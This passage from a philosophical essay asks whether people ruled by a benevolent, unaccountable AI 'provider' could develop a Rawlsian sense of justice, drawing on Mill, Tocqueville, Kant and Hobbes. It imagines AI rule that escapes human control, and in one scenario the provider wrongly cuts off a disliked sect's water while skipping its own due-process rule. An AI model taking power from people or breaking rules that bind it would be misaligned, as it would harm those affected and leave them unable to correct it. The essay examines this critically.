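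Under Rawls's third law, Anna can acquire a sense of justice only if she has already formed attachments to other people. She can form these with her family and the rowing club, so she doesn't need to be the provider's friend.

### The case that Anna would acquire a sense of justice

By thirty, Anna has a husband, a small son and several old friends from the club. When her husband fell ill, he got the same treatment anyone else would have. One of her friends writes rude poems about the provider and has not been punished for it. Anna can see that the institutions she lives under have benefited the people she loves.

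The third law requires people to recognise that they benefit from institutions everyone knows to be just, and it does not mention voting. The provider's rules on income, speech and religion are fair and public, and everyone benefits from them. If people come to care about principles by seeing how those principles have helped their friends and families, Anna has many examples. Two of the three elements that Rawls thought would strengthen the result are also present, since the provider cares for people almost unconditionally and explains its rules.

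The third law also allows that these people could acquire a sense of justice. Rawls writes that a person acquires one "given that" its conditions hold, but he doesn't say the conditions are necessary, as he does for the child's love of its parents. If they were necessary, hardly anyone would ever have had a sense of justice, because no actual society has fully satisfied his principles. In section 77, he blames failures to develop the capacity on "unjust and impoverished social circumstances" or on chance, and the standard case is unjust but not impoverished.

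### The case that she would not

Anna's society withholds political liberty, so it is unjust by Rawls's standard and fails the third law's main condition. It also fails the public-knowledge condition, because people cannot know that a society is just if it isn't.

One can reach a similar verdict without Rawls's principles. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines people as unfree if anyone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. On that definition, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler dominates its subjects if they have no effective way to contest its decisions.

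If a condition of the third law fails, the law no longer gives us a reason to expect a sense of justice, but one could still form. To argue convincingly that it wouldn't, we also need to explain what would form instead. The most likely answer is gratitude. Anna receives her income from the provider, on terms she had no part in setting and could not have refused. She would naturally attribute it to the provider's kindness, and so become like the gardener who leaves the tap alone out of devotion. On this view, the condition about justice matters because people respond differently to a share they are entitled to than to a present.

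If people sincerely but wrongly believed that their society was just, the effect might be much the same for a while as if it were, since Rawls says that people's social feelings depend on their beliefs about justice as well as on the facts. But the mistake would be an unstable basis for a sense of justice. The more Anna thought about fair terms between equals, the more likely she would be to ask why one party never has to answer to the others. In Rawls's well-ordered society, understanding the principles better gives people more reason to support their institutions, but in Anna's it would give them less.

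The case for answering no is convincing as an argument that Anna would not come to support the whole order out of a sense of justice, but much weaker as an argument that she would not come to care about the fair parts of it.

### What a "corresponding" sense of justice would be

Someone who expects the laws to work could reply that the provider's society only has to produce the sense of justice that corresponds to its own conception of justice. Rawls gives this reply some support. In a footnote on page 404, he says the morality of principles may take its content from any of the traditional philosophical doctrines he discusses, and he defines stability for institutions that are just by their own conception. So we need to know what the provider's conception is.

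People ruled by a generous provider might believe that whatever the provider decides is just. They could hold this belief firmly all their lives, but it would not help them settle a dispute the provider had not decided, and they could never use it to judge the provider. Adults committed to this conception of justice would be following what Rawls calls the morality of authority, expressed as a principle.

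The provider might instead aim at the greatest total well-being and treat itself as the best judge of how to achieve it. This is a real principle, and people could in theory use it to criticize the provider. But it would face Rawls's objection to utilitarianism, that those who lose out have no reason to feel friendly towards those who gain. In ordinary years, equal incomes and personal liberties would keep the losses small. The problem would appear if, for example, the provider flooded a village to save a city and expected the villagers to be glad about it.

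The most promising possibility is that people take the published rules as fair terms among neighbours. Everyone gets the same income and personal liberties, and nobody suffers a penalty without a reason that counts under the rules. Anna gains when her neighbours keep to these terms, and they gain when she does, so this conception of justice contains the reciprocity that Rawls thinks a strong sense of justice needs. If the terms apply to everyone, they also bind the provider, and Anna could see that a provider that broke them had done wrong even though she could not remove it.

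Allegiance to these terms would be a sense of justice, though a truncated one, because it would leave out political liberty. It would also have to include an explanation of why the provider is exempt from control. "It knows best" is a poor explanation, because someone can know more than we do without having a right to rule us. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Rost cites, calls this mistake the "expert/boss fallacy". A better explanation might be that human majorities with a veto would use it against minorities. One could at least put that argument to equals, and Anna might accept it without thinking less of herself. If she came to reject it, her sense of justice would start to turn her against the arrangement.

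### Whether people who can give nothing back can answer in kind

All of this assumes that Anna can respond to good treatment as Rawls describes. His laws depend on reciprocity, but the provider needs nothing from her.

The economics of bargaining gives an idea of how one-sided the relationship is. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* uses a solution by the mathematician John Nash, in which two parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. Each party's gain is what it gets beyond its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. Suppose there are 100 units to divide and people receive x of them. If each side would have 20 without a deal, the solution maximises (x − 20)(80 − x), and people get 50. If the provider would have 90 without a deal and people would have nothing, it maximises x(10 − x), and people get 5. If the provider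 would have all 100 without a deal, people get nothing.

The same paper quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who says that people keep their bargaining power as long as they are indispensable for creating value. In the standard case people are not indispensable, so the income they receive from the provider each month is a gift they could never have bargained for.

Thomas Hobbes thought that people's reactions to such gifts depend on who gives them. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he says that when someone we consider an equal gives us more than we can hope to repay, we pretend to love them but feel "secret hatred", like a debtor who would prefer never to see the creditor again. When the giver is someone we acknowledge as a superior, we are inclined to love them, because the obligation does not lower us any further and our thanks count as repayment.

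If Hobbes is right, Anna would find it easier to love an AI provider than a ruling group of humans. But she would have to accept that she was the AI's inferior, and this would draw her towards devotion. If humans ruled and she believed that all people are equals, she would resent their gifts. A subject with a sense of justice might therefore be less grateful to human rulers than a subject without one.

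Aristotle demanded less of people who cannot repay. He thought friendship requires us only to do what we can, not to match what we received, and that we can honour gods and parents without repaying them in full. But he also thought that a son, whose position Anna shares, always remains in his father's debt, so a father may disown his son but a son may not disown his father.

Rawls does not require repayment either, since a baby repays nothing. To him, answering in kind means caring about the good of those who care about ours. So the provider must have a good of its own for Anna to care about. A human group has one, and *Artificial Persons* argues that even an AI system without experiences could have a conception of its own good, and that things could go better or worse for it depending on whether it succeeded in, say, learning or helping the needy.

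If the provider's good consists in people living well, Anna can return its generosity by treating her neighbours well, much as a grateful pupil might become a teacher. This seems the most plausible way for her to move from gratitude to fairness among equals. At first she would do it for the provider's sake, but on Rawls's account she would have to come to care about fair terms for their own sake. It helps that some of those neighbours are already her friends.

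There is also an old argument that people as weak as Anna are outside justice altogether. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, quotes a passage in which David Hume imagines rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. Hume thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. *Hume on Resentment* explains that Hume did not count our dealings with them as a society, because a society requires a degree of equality. In the standard case, human beings are in the position of these creatures and receive the gentle treatment.

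Rawls rejects Hume's conclusion. In section 77, he says we owe equal justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice and a conception of their own good, however weak they are. But he also includes rough equality of power among the conditions that make cooperation necessary. *Artificial Persons* raises the concern that an AI might be able to cooperate fairly but have no need to, and cites Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in a city. This concern applies to the provider's motives but not to Anna's, because she and her neighbours depend on fair terms with one another as much as people usually do.

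### Whether the provider demands self-sacrifice

The standard case is a poor fit for Rawls's warning that a society-wide morality of authority demands self-sacrifice and belittles people. The provider has no great cause that it wants people to make sacrifices for, and it leaves the rowing club alone. It does deny people political power, but someone who has never had any may not feel this as a sacrifice.

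Rawls also cites John Stuart Mill's view that rules holding us to the just claims of others do not harm us, whereas restraint based only on someone's displeasure blunts our nature if we submit to it. Most of the provider's rules would pass this test. Anna, for example, knows that she goes without a full bath in August because her neighbours need water too. A curfew that the provider refused to explain would not pass.

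The part of the charge about belittling people is harder to dismiss, because a ruler can belittle people without asking anything of them. Anna's parents gave her a sense of her own worth partly by encouraging her efforts. The provider makes every important decision better than Anna could and never needs her opinion. She might conclude that her judgment is worth little, and so be more likely to defer to the provider when it was wrong.

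### When the provider cuts off a disliked minority

Suppose thirty families from a small sect live on the edge of Anna's town. They preach loudly outside the school, refuse to join anything and keep pigs upwind of everyone else, and almost nobody likes them. During a drought, the provider concludes from faulty readings that they have been stealing water. It cuts off their supply and their income, and everyone else's ration goes up slightly. The provider's own rules say that an accused household must first see the evidence and have a chance to reply, but it skips this step.

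A neighbour who complies out of prudence will first want to know whether the same thing could happen to him. He may complain forcefully about the missing step if he thinks it could, but he will keep quiet and enjoy the extra water if he thinks only the sect is at risk. He can be alarmed or annoyed, but Rawls says that people who act justly only when it suits them cannot feel indignation, because they do not accept the principles that would explain it.

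The devoted neighbour assumes that the provider has its reasons, and she already had doubts about those families. She may well report someone who carries water to them at night, and with a clear conscience, because she believes she is helping.

Those who have reached only the morality of association will respond according to whom they know. Rawls observes that someone who cares for a person is indignant when others plan to treat that person unjustly. One man in the town used to work with a father from the sect, so he takes water to that household and argues on its behalf. It doesn't occur to him to help the other twenty-nine households. The sect has few friends outside, so this loyalty will not protect it much.

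Anna dislikes the sect as much as anyone, but if she has come to care about fair terms among neighbours, she will still be indignant, and she will feel guilty about using her share of the extra water. She will ask the provider to publish the evidence, point out the rule it has broken and try to persuade the rowing club to sign a complaint. She might obey an order not to reconnect the pipes, since defying it could make things worse for the families, but she will not pretend that they deserved to be cut off.

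None of these people can make the provider put things right. In Rawls's well-ordered society, wrongdoers' guilt helps to restore just arrangements. Here the provider is the wrongdoer, so much depends on whether it has anything like guilt. If it reads Anna's complaint, admits the mistake, apologises and compensates the families, it will show most of the signs by which Rawls recognises guilt among associates. It could also say that it deserved a penalty, but nobody could impose one.

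Suppose the provider does all this after three weeks. The prudent neighbour is relieved. The devoted one takes the apology as further proof of the provider's goodness and greets the families warmly the next morning. If Anna's sense of justice extends only to the published rules, she will be largely satisfied once the provider explains how it came to skip a step. If it extends to Rawls's two principles in full, she will also ask why thirty families had to wait for the party that wronged them to change its mind. The provider could not answer that satisfactorily without giving up some of its power.

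## Whether people need a political voice to develop a sense of justice

Anna objected to the sect's treatment because she had learned to judge public decisions by principles. Several philosophers thought that people rarely learn this unless they have some part in governing, and Rawls partly agreed. If they were right, a provider could be generous, fair and open for generations and few people would learn to judge its decisions as Anna did.

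### Mill's perfect despot

People in Victorian Britain often said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill called this a "radical and most pernicious misconception". He first pointed out that the despot would have to know how every branch of government was working in every district, with only twenty-four hours a day to find out. He then assumed for the sake of argument that a despot could do this. A provider with advanced AI actually could, which leaves Mill's objection about the effect of despotism on the people.

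Mill expected people under a good despot to become "mentally passive", partly because few people think hard about a question when their conclusions will have no practical effect. They would still use their wits at work and at home, and some scholars and officials would know more about public affairs. But most people would know public affairs only as someone knows a craft without ever having handled its tools. Mill expected their feelings to shrink too, because he held that action sustains feeling, even in families, where affection depends on what people freely do for one another. So people with nothing to do for their country would stop caring about it and turn to comfort and amusement.

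Later in the chapter, *Considerations on Representative Government* describes what people learn from public duties. Someone who serves on a jury or in a parish office has to weigh other people's interests and set aside private preferences when claims conflict. They usually work with more practised people who can explain the reasons. Without such experience, Mill thought, people feel they owe society nothing beyond obedience to the law, and they see their neighbours as rivals because they never undertake anything together. If everyone lived like this, the best a lawmaker could hope for would be "a flock of sheep innocently nibbling the grass side by side".

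Mill's evidence for this is thin. He compares the Greek cities with the Persian provinces, and Switzerland, Holland and England with Austria, but these places differed in many ways besides their form of government. His sweeping judgments about the character of whole peoples are also unreliable. His argument is more useful as a hypothesis about what people learn from practice.

The hypothesis is more convincing about thought than about feeling. Anna has little reason to study a forty-year flood plan if nothing she concludes will change it. But she does a great deal with other people, and by Mill's own principle, washing boats on cold evenings should maintain her affection for the rowing club. She and her neighbours share joint undertakings, so they are not just rivals, though she shares far fewer with strangers.

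Mill also doubted that a despot could educate people well and keep them passive. He thought that any education that makes people more than machines eventually makes them want to control their own actions. His example was the eighteenth-century French philosophers, whom the Jesuits had taught. So he expected a good despot's subjects either to become passive or to demand a share of power. That demand could come from a sense of justice, as it would if Anna concluded that nobody should hold the provider's position.

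Mill worried especially about the next ruler. He thought nearly two generations of mild rule under Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. This matters for Rawls's idea of stability, which depends on people responding when their institutions become unjust. Anna grew up after about forty years of the provider's rule, and if Mill was right, her generation might already be less able to respond than her grandparents were.

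### Tocqueville and Kant on guardianship

Mill thought people would suffer from having no public business. The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville worried at least as much about people losing control of their private affairs. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a new kind of power over democratic peoples, "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", that would supply their needs, arrange their pleasures and manage their main concerns. Tocqueville said it would be like a parent's authority if it prepared people for adulthood, but it would try to keep them in perpetual childhood. In Rawls's terms, people under such a power would never leave the morality of authority.

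Tocqueville was inclined to think freedom less necessary in major matters than in small ones, if people could be secure in one without the other. Orders about small things frustrate people every day, until they give up using their own will, whereas major commands affect fewer people and less often. He didn't think elections would cure this, because people who no longer manage their own affairs would choose their rulers badly. He still preferred an elected guardian to an unaccountable one, because people who obey an elected government can at least imagine they are obeying themselves.

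In small matters, the standard case is much freer than the society Tocqueville feared. Nobody dictates how Anna's club organises its boats. But too much help could also make people lose the habit of running things themselves. Suppose the provider's AI offered the club a fairer rota each season and a sensible settlement of every quarrel. The members would have a good reason to accept each time, and after ten years they might have no practice in settling anything. Tocqueville recommended voluntary associations, local bodies made up of private citizens, a free press, and courts that must hear even the humblest complaint. A provider could allow all of these without giving up final authority.

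Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), called a paternal government "the greatest conceivable despotism". Such a government treats its subjects as a father treats young children. They must wait for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and only kindness leads the ruler to want them to be happy at all. The reference entry *Despotism* explains that Kant contrasted this with a patriotic government, which treats citizens as independent people who can decide for themselves what makes them happy. The provider is mostly not paternal in this sense, since it lets people worship, marry and live as they like.

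Benevolent AI rule also fails Kant's requirement that laws come from the united will of the people, which he based on the idea that people can be unjust to others but not to themselves. But he applied this requirement less strictly than it sounds. In his state, the head of state can coerce everyone else and nobody can coerce the head of state. A law is just if the people could possibly have agreed to it, even if they would refuse when asked. Kant also denied the vote to women, servants and anyone who sold their labour rather than a product, so a wig-maker could vote and a barber could not. He was describing people's rights, and he did not claim that the barber would lack moral motives because he had no vote.

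Kant described how people without political power could learn to think for themselves. In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), he defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He admitted that immaturity is comfortable, since we can rely on a book for our understanding, a pastor for our conscience and a doctor for our diet. His remedy was free public argument. An officer on duty must carry out an order but may publish a criticism of it, and a citizen must pay a tax but may argue in print that it is unjust. Kant approved of the policy he attributed to Frederick the Great of Prussia: "Argue as much as you want and about what you want, but obey!" He thought a ruler with a disciplined army could risk more open argument than a republic could. He expected the habit of free thinking to make people gradually more capable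 of acting freely and to influence the government too.

Kant and Mill disagreed about whether people would bother to argue when the ruler was free to ignore them. Both expected only a few to begin. Kant thought those few would spread the habit, while Mill thought most people would see no point in taking it up. If the provider sometimes changed a plan because of an argument, and people saw this happen, they would have the practical incentive that Mill thought they needed.

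Mill considered a despot who allowed a free press, local self-management and elected councils, and agreed that this would remove much of the harm of despotism. But he thought most people would eventually oppose something the despot wanted. A despot who gave way would become a constitutional king, and one who refused would sooner or later have to give way or be replaced. Mill assumed that the people could win such a struggle. Against a provider with advanced AI, they probably couldn't. They might argue for generations without ever winning on a matter important to the provider, and many of them would presumably stop arguing.

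### Rawls on political participation

Rawls gives reasons on both sides in sections 36 and 37 of *A Theory of Justice*. On page 202, he reports the classical liberal view that political liberty matters less in itself than freedom of conscience and freedom of the person. On this view, if we had to choose between them, we should prefer a good sovereign who respected those two freedoms and upheld the rule of law. Rawls says we seldom have to choose, but that his priority of liberty allows us to treat some liberties as less essential if their main role is to protect the others.

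On page 205, Rawls compares government to a ship whose passengers let the captain steer because the captain knows more than they do and wants just as much to arrive safely. He is explaining Mill's proposal to give better-educated people extra votes, which Rawls says may be perfectly just if the comparison holds. The ruling AI knows far more than any captain, but it may not share the passengers' interest in arriving safely. A captain risks drowning with the passengers, but an AI that no longer needs people could survive a disaster that killed them.

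Mill's proposal also left everyone with at least one vote. Rawls says on page 203 that anyone who defends unequal political liberty must show that the people with less of it would accept the inequality in return for better protection of their other liberties. A provider could try to argue that its rule protects minorities better than voters would, but it could not appeal to the ample income it pays.

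Rawls also denies that everyone has a duty to be active in politics. In a well-governed state, he says, perhaps only a small fraction of people would spend much of their time on it (p. 200). If a sense of justice required regular political activity, most citizens of his ideal society would lack one, which is a serious problem for a simple version of Mill's argument. However, Rawls expects the active few to come more or less equally from all parts of society, and the inactive majority still have the status of equal citizens. Someone who never goes to a meeting knows that they could, and other people have a reason to try to persuade them.

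On pages 205 and 206, Rawls argues that political liberty is more than a means of protection. Society expects citizens to vote and therefore to have political opinions. To form and defend those opinions, they have to consider other people's interests and appeal to principles that others can accept. When the public sees that everyone's beliefs and interests count, a kind of friendship can develop among citizens. Without this, Rawls says, following Mill, people withdraw into their smaller associations, and their affection may not reach beyond their family or a narrow circle of friends. He concludes that equal political liberty lays the basis for the sense of duty that just institutions need to remain stable. He also thinks it strengthens people's sense of their own worth.

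These pages add no evidence to Mill's, and they say only that political liberty strengthens moral feeling and gives it a basis, not that nobody could acquire a sense of justice without it. But they do identify something that Anna's club cannot give her. At the club, she has to justify herself to about thirty people, most of whom she likes, whereas a voter arguing about water policy has to find reasons that would satisfy strangers and people she can't stand. We should therefore expect a population without political liberty to be less fair to outsiders, such as members of an unpopular sect, than to its friends.

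### A hearing without a vote

*The Law of Peoples* (Rawls 1999), which is about how liberal societies should treat other societies, comes closer to the standard case. One kind of society it discusses is a benevolent absolutism, which honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful part in political decisions. The standard case is an example. Rawls says that a benevolent absolutism is not well-ordered, even though he uses "well-ordered" more loosely here than in *A Theory of Justice* and applies it to some societies without equal votes, which he calls "decent".

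Rawls's example of a decent society is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where only Muslims can hold high office. Everyone belongs to a group, and each group is represented by a body that includes some of its members. The rulers must consult all these bodies and weigh their claims before deciding. Anyone who objects through their group is entitled to a conscientious reply. They may protest again if they explain what is wrong with the reply, and the government then owes them a fuller answer. He calls this system a decent consultation hierarchy.

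Consultation is enough for Rawls's purpose partly because he is asking what liberal societies should tolerate, and he accepts that a decent society is not fully just by liberal principles. But he also thinks consultation helps distinguish law from mere commands. In a decent society, people see their legal duties as fitting an idea of the common good that takes everyone's basic interests into account. Officials must sincerely believe that the law follows this idea, and they show their sincerity by answering objections. Rawls says on page 72 that if officials refused to listen because they judged dissenters too incompetent to understand, the result would be a "paternalistic regime". So by 1999 he could describe people who had no equal vote but still had real moral duties under the law and could recognise them.

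A provider could set up a consultation hierarchy, but it would often be right that dissenters were incompetent. If Anna objected to the flood plan, the provider might truthfully reply that she couldn't follow the calculations. Rost distinguishes reasoning that we can't inspect because we lack the tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. Better explanations would not solve the second problem. The provider could still give Anna a proper answer about the parts she could judge, such as who would bear the risk and what compensation they would get.

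*Benevolent absolutism* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, argues that people in a society without even consultation could not voluntarily affirm its principles of justice, because they would have no say in political decisions. Their institutions might still satisfy some of those principles. The entry argues that social cooperation requires people to exchange reasons as well as benefits, and in a benevolent absolutism political decisions are entirely one-sided.

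This argument is persuasive about the relationship between the provider and its subjects, but it seems too strong as a claim about what subjects can sincerely believe. Many women who campaigned for the right to vote freely affirmed principles of justice before they had that right. Anna and her neighbours can exchange reasons with one another even if the provider ignores them. They can affirm the principle behind the water ration, although they can't help make it law.

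Huseby (2018), in *In or Out?*, considers it oppression to deny people all political participation, and proposes adding a right to participate to Rawls's list of human rights. But Huseby suggests that even the law of a benevolent absolutism might create some real moral duties, because it protects valuable rights and because society needs some obedience to remain stable. On this view, Anna may be right to feel bound by the water ration. Huseby doubts that these duties would be as general or as robust as those in a decent society. Huseby also values the opportunity to dissent because it makes long-term reform possible, as in Rawls's imagined Kazanistan, where dissent has led to important reforms in women's rights.

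Reidy's *Moral Psychology, Stability and The Law of Peoples* (2017) connects Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* with the moral psychology of *A Theory of Justice* and notes a parallel between his account of how individuals develop and his account of political societies. If we extend the parallel, a benevolent absolutism resembles the morality of authority. A decent society, which treats people first as members of groups, resembles the morality of association, and a liberal democracy resembles the morality of principles. But this parallel describes institutions, and people's moral development can be ahead of or behind the institutions they live under. Reformers are usually ahead, for example, and many voters in democracies are behind because they simply vote as their friends do.

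### The objection to a kind master

Even a good consultation system would be insecure if the provider could abolish it. Mill wrote that people under an indulgent despot could enjoy a great deal of liberty but would never forget that they "held it on sufferance" and were legally slaves, though with a kind master. Pettit's republican view supports the same objection, because it holds that arbitrary power makes people unfree even if no one uses it.

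Denying people a political voice gives them an objectionable status, but that status might not change their character. To show that it would affect their moral development, we need to explain how, and Mill offers two explanations. One is that people without full citizenship know their success depends on the impression they make on those in power. They might then learn to please their rulers instead of judging them. The other is that people stop trying when they are certain their efforts are useless, and that this certainty discourages them more effectively than a prohibition would.

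The first explanation is weak in the standard case, because a provider that pays everyone equally and follows its own rules gives people little reason to flatter it. After forty years under such a provider, Anna might well forget what Mill thought nobody could. She would not become servile, but she might not be very watchful.

The second explanation is more worrying. Rost points out that people dominated by an ordinary institution can try to restructure its oversight, narrow its powers or replace its officials. But if the provider dominates people because it is so much more capable than they are, they may have no such reform to propose. Anna could be as willing to reform faulty institutions as Rawls expects, but never get the chance. Rost does not assess how this would affect her, and says that effects on human agency and development lie outside the paper's framework.

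### Four degrees of voice

A provider that wanted its subjects to care about justice could choose how much of a voice to give them. Suppose it plans a flood wall that will protect Anna's town but submerge farmland downstream every few years.

If the townspeople have no voice, the provider announces the wall and publishes its reasons. Anna can read them, discuss them with her friends and write an article attacking them. Kant thought that this kind of freedom could be enough, and she might learn from it to tell good public reasons from bad ones. But nobody asks for her opinion, so it makes no difference to the wall if she never thinks about the farmers, and she may never notice that she has overlooked them.

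Under consultation, the provider asks groups of townspeople and groups of farmers for their views and replies to each. The townspeople hear what the wall would do to the farms, and they have to offer reasons that go beyond their own convenience. Mill thought that even assemblies that seldom thwarted a ruler could give their members a political education to carry home to their districts. But he recommended them mainly for bringing scattered communities together under a king, and he thought it discouraging for people to have to plead "from outside the door". Consultation can also teach each group to push its own claim as hard as it can and leave the provider to be fair to everyone. The provider could discourage this by asking the town and the farmers to agree on a joint proposal.

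Under local self-government, the provider might decide only how much floodwater the valley must be able to hold. The town and the farmers would decide together where to build the wall and how much compensation to pay. They would have to weigh the claims themselves, and if the town cheated the farmers, it could not blame the provider. This is probably the most important step for moral development, because people get practice in being fair when they have the power to be unfair. A provider could allow local self-government in the standard case, so long as it kept the final say.

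An AI that left local matters to people would have to accept worse decisions than its own. Rost cites the political philosopher Andreas Follesdal for the view that local self-government has value in itself, even when a higher authority would do better. But Rost expects local self-government to shrink under a far more capable authority. People may hand over one matter after another because the authority handles them better. The authority may also gain powers in an emergency and keep them afterwards, and complex problems rarely stay within one district. Local practice is also limited because, as Mill observed, villagers may be used to running their village and still have little sympathy for anyone outside it. The wall is therefore a better exercise than the rowing rota, because it involves the farmers, who are outsiders.

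If people could remove the provider, the society would no longer be the standard case. They would have a reason to ask whether the whole arrangement was fair, including the provider's own position. Even those who were not interested in the question would have the equal status that Rawls thought important. But Tocqueville warned that people who manage nothing for themselves between elections will soon be unable to vote well. Rost adds that a legal power to override a ruler is not enough if people lack the practical ability to use it. If the provider had run the hospitals and reservoirs for forty years, and the townspeople had never even chosen where to put a wall, they would probably be too frightened to vote it out.

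## Whether a sense of justice would be good for people ruled this way

Suppose Anna has acquired a sense of justice anyway, from her parents, the rowing club and a few dealings with the farmers downstream. Because of it, she takes less water than she could get away with, and she has spent weeks arguing for thirty families she can't stand. She might ask whether she would be better off caring less. People's desires change slowly, so she could not stop caring overnight, but she could let the habit lapse, and in ten years she might not miss it.

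### Why a just person might still ask

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life she would choose if she knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. Someone who wants above all to be just will choose a plan that includes justice, but Rawls considers that answer trivial. He therefore sets aside her wish to be just and asks whether her other aims would give her reason to keep it. If they would, justice and her good are congruent. He is not trying to convert an egoist, and he assumes that her society is just and that everyone else in it has a sense of justice, neither of which Anna can assume.

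The political philosopher Brian Barry thought it unnecessary to show that a sense of justice is good for the person who has it, because people can do their duty simply out of a sense of duty. Chow (2006), in *Congruence, Rationality and Teleology*, quotes Barry's example of someone who would benefit from a trip round the world but cannot justly afford it. They can stay at home and still believe the trip would have been good for them.

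Samuel Freeman (2003), in *Congruence and the Good of Justice*, replies that Rawls agreed people can act from duty. But this does not show that they will do so regularly when it requires sacrifice, and a sincere desire can still harm the person who has it. People might suspect, for example, that their sense of justice was planted by those in power or left over from childhood obedience. Freeman thinks such suspicions would weaken their sense of justice.

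Anna has better grounds for both suspicions than most people, since she has lived under one authority all her life and it may have run her school. Her best evidence against them is that her principles sometimes lead her to judge the provider wrong, as they did when it cut off the sect. She would have more reason to distrust her conscience if she had only ever felt bound to obey.

Rawls also needed congruence to keep a just society stable. Boettcher (2013), reviewing Paul Weithman's book *Why Political Liberalism?*, explains that Weithman treats stability as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, where each person gains by cheating whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all cheat than if none do.

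Suppose a hundred households share a reservoir. Each household that keeps to the ration gives up 3 units of comfort and adds 0.1 to the comfort of every household, including its own. If all comply, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. If only Anna's household cheats, it gains 9.9. If every household cheats, none gains anything.

Suppose that deceiving honest neighbours would leave Anna 4 units worse off, through strain and spoiled friendships. Cheating would then leave her with 5.9, so she does better to comply. But if everyone else cheated, she would have nobody to deceive and so would avoid that loss, while complying alone would leave her with −2.9. This is why Rawls tries to show only that being just is the best reply to other people who are just.

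A provider could get the same result with a fine of 4 units, so order in the standard case does not depend on congruence, unlike in Rawls's society. But no fine would make Anna object when the provider itself did wrong.

### Deceiving people and hurting friends

Rawls gives four main reasons for keeping a sense of justice (pp. 499–501). One is that pretending to have it is a burden. Someone who professed the accepted principles but was ready to cheat would have to take precautions and keep up a pose, and would find it harder to behave naturally. Rawls concedes that this burden is often light in actual societies, where other people's squalid behavior makes one's own deceit easier to bear.

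Anna would have to deceive her husband and her friends, not the provider. She can't fool the provider if it reads every meter, and she doesn't need to if it doesn't care why she obeys. If her husband and friends are fair people, this reason for having a sense of justice holds for her almost as well as it would in Rawls's society.

If people are mostly devoted to the provider, however, someone with a sense of justice may be the one who has to hide her views. Suppose Anna has come to believe that nobody should hold the provider's position. When her friends toast the provider at the club dinner, she has to pretend to agree or spoil the evening. She would not be punished for speaking up, but the strain of pretending, which Rawls describes, would count against her sense of justice being good for her.

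Another reason is that caring about our friends includes wanting to be fair to them, and we usually can't choose whom our cheating will hurt. Rawls gives the example of cheating on taxes, which hurts everyone, friends included. In the standard case, the strength of this reason depends on how well the provider protects people from the effects of one another's cheating. If it could make up every shortage from its reserves, Anna's extra bath would hurt nobody she knew, but if the reserves ran low in a dry summer, her friends would go short.

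Affection also does less to protect outsiders. Rawls expects ties in a well-ordered society to spread so widely that people can't cheat strangers without hurting those they love, but in Anna's town they sometimes can. When the provider cut off the sect, the other residents knew they were getting the sect's water.

Rawls admits that a just person may suffer badly, or even die, for being just. He compares this with love, which also exposes people to loss, though few people give up love for that reason. If love is worth its risks in the world as it is, he argues, a sense of justice should be worth its risks in a society where other people are just. Weithman, reviewing Freeman's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, considers this the main argument for congruence.

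Much of the comparison with love applies to Anna, whose ruler is kinder than most in history. But love usually brings only a risk of loss, while a commitment to political equality would certainly disappoint Anna all her life. She would be more like someone who loves a person they can never help. If she is committed only to fair terms among neighbours, she will usually see those terms kept, and the comparison is much more favorable.

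### What people would still do together

The third reason depends on a claim about motivation that Rawls calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, "human beings enjoy the exercise of their realized capacities", and they enjoy it more as the capacity grows or the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. Rawls means this as a tendency that fear or tiredness can outweigh. Practice also gets harder as skill increases, so people stop improving when further gains are no longer worth the effort.

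Rawls says the Aristotelian Principle has a companion effect. We enjoy watching other people use well-trained abilities, and we want to be able to do the same things ourselves. Since nobody has time to develop all their abilities, we also depend on others to do things we might have done. Rawls imagines musicians who could each have learned any instrument in the orchestra, but who each choose one and realise all their powers together when they play.

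Rawls calls a group like this a social union. Its members share a final end and value their common activity for itself. Wanting the same thing is not enough, since the opposing American Civil War generals Grant and Lee both wanted to hold Richmond. The opposite of a social union is what he calls private society, in which people use institutions only as means to their own separate ends.

Most of this would remain if nobody needed human work. Rawls's favorite examples are games, and players want a good game whether or not it produces anything. A machine that rowed faster than Anna would not spoil her race. Rawls says the absolute level of people's achievement is irrelevant to whether they feel their efforts are worthwhile. For that, they need at least one group whose activities suit their abilities and whose members appreciate what they do.

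People would still lose some appreciation, because much of what they get now comes from being useful, as a plumber or a nurse is. Some would find no substitute in a choir or a sports club. They might also turn to machines for appreciation. Rawls says that praise supports us when it comes from those we esteem and whose company we enjoy, and many people might feel this way about an AI that was never bored by them. They would then need one another less and have less reason to stay on fair terms.

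But Rawls's argument for congruence depends on people taking part in more than clubs. He describes a well-ordered society as a "social union of social unions", in which citizens share the aim of making their institutions just. He considers this collective activity the highest form of human flourishing, and says that people can take full part in it only if they affirm their sense of justice. In the standard case the provider does most of the work of making institutions just. Anna can help keep the water ration fair by sticking to it, and she can enjoy watching a well-run society as she might enjoy a concert, but she has no part in running it.

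So she has this reason to keep her sense of justice in small groups and in local affairs, if the provider leaves those to people. The reason is much weaker in the society as a whole. A generous provider could easily rule a society with thousands of happy clubs whose members saw public institutions only as services to use.

### Expressing one's nature as free and equal

Rawls's remaining reason comes from Kant. People in a well-ordered society think of themselves as free and equal, and want to live accordingly. In the original position they would choose principles simply as free and equal rational beings, so they express that nature when they act on those principles. The wish to express it is therefore, in practice, the wish to be just. By the Aristotelian Principle, people will experience acting this way as a good.

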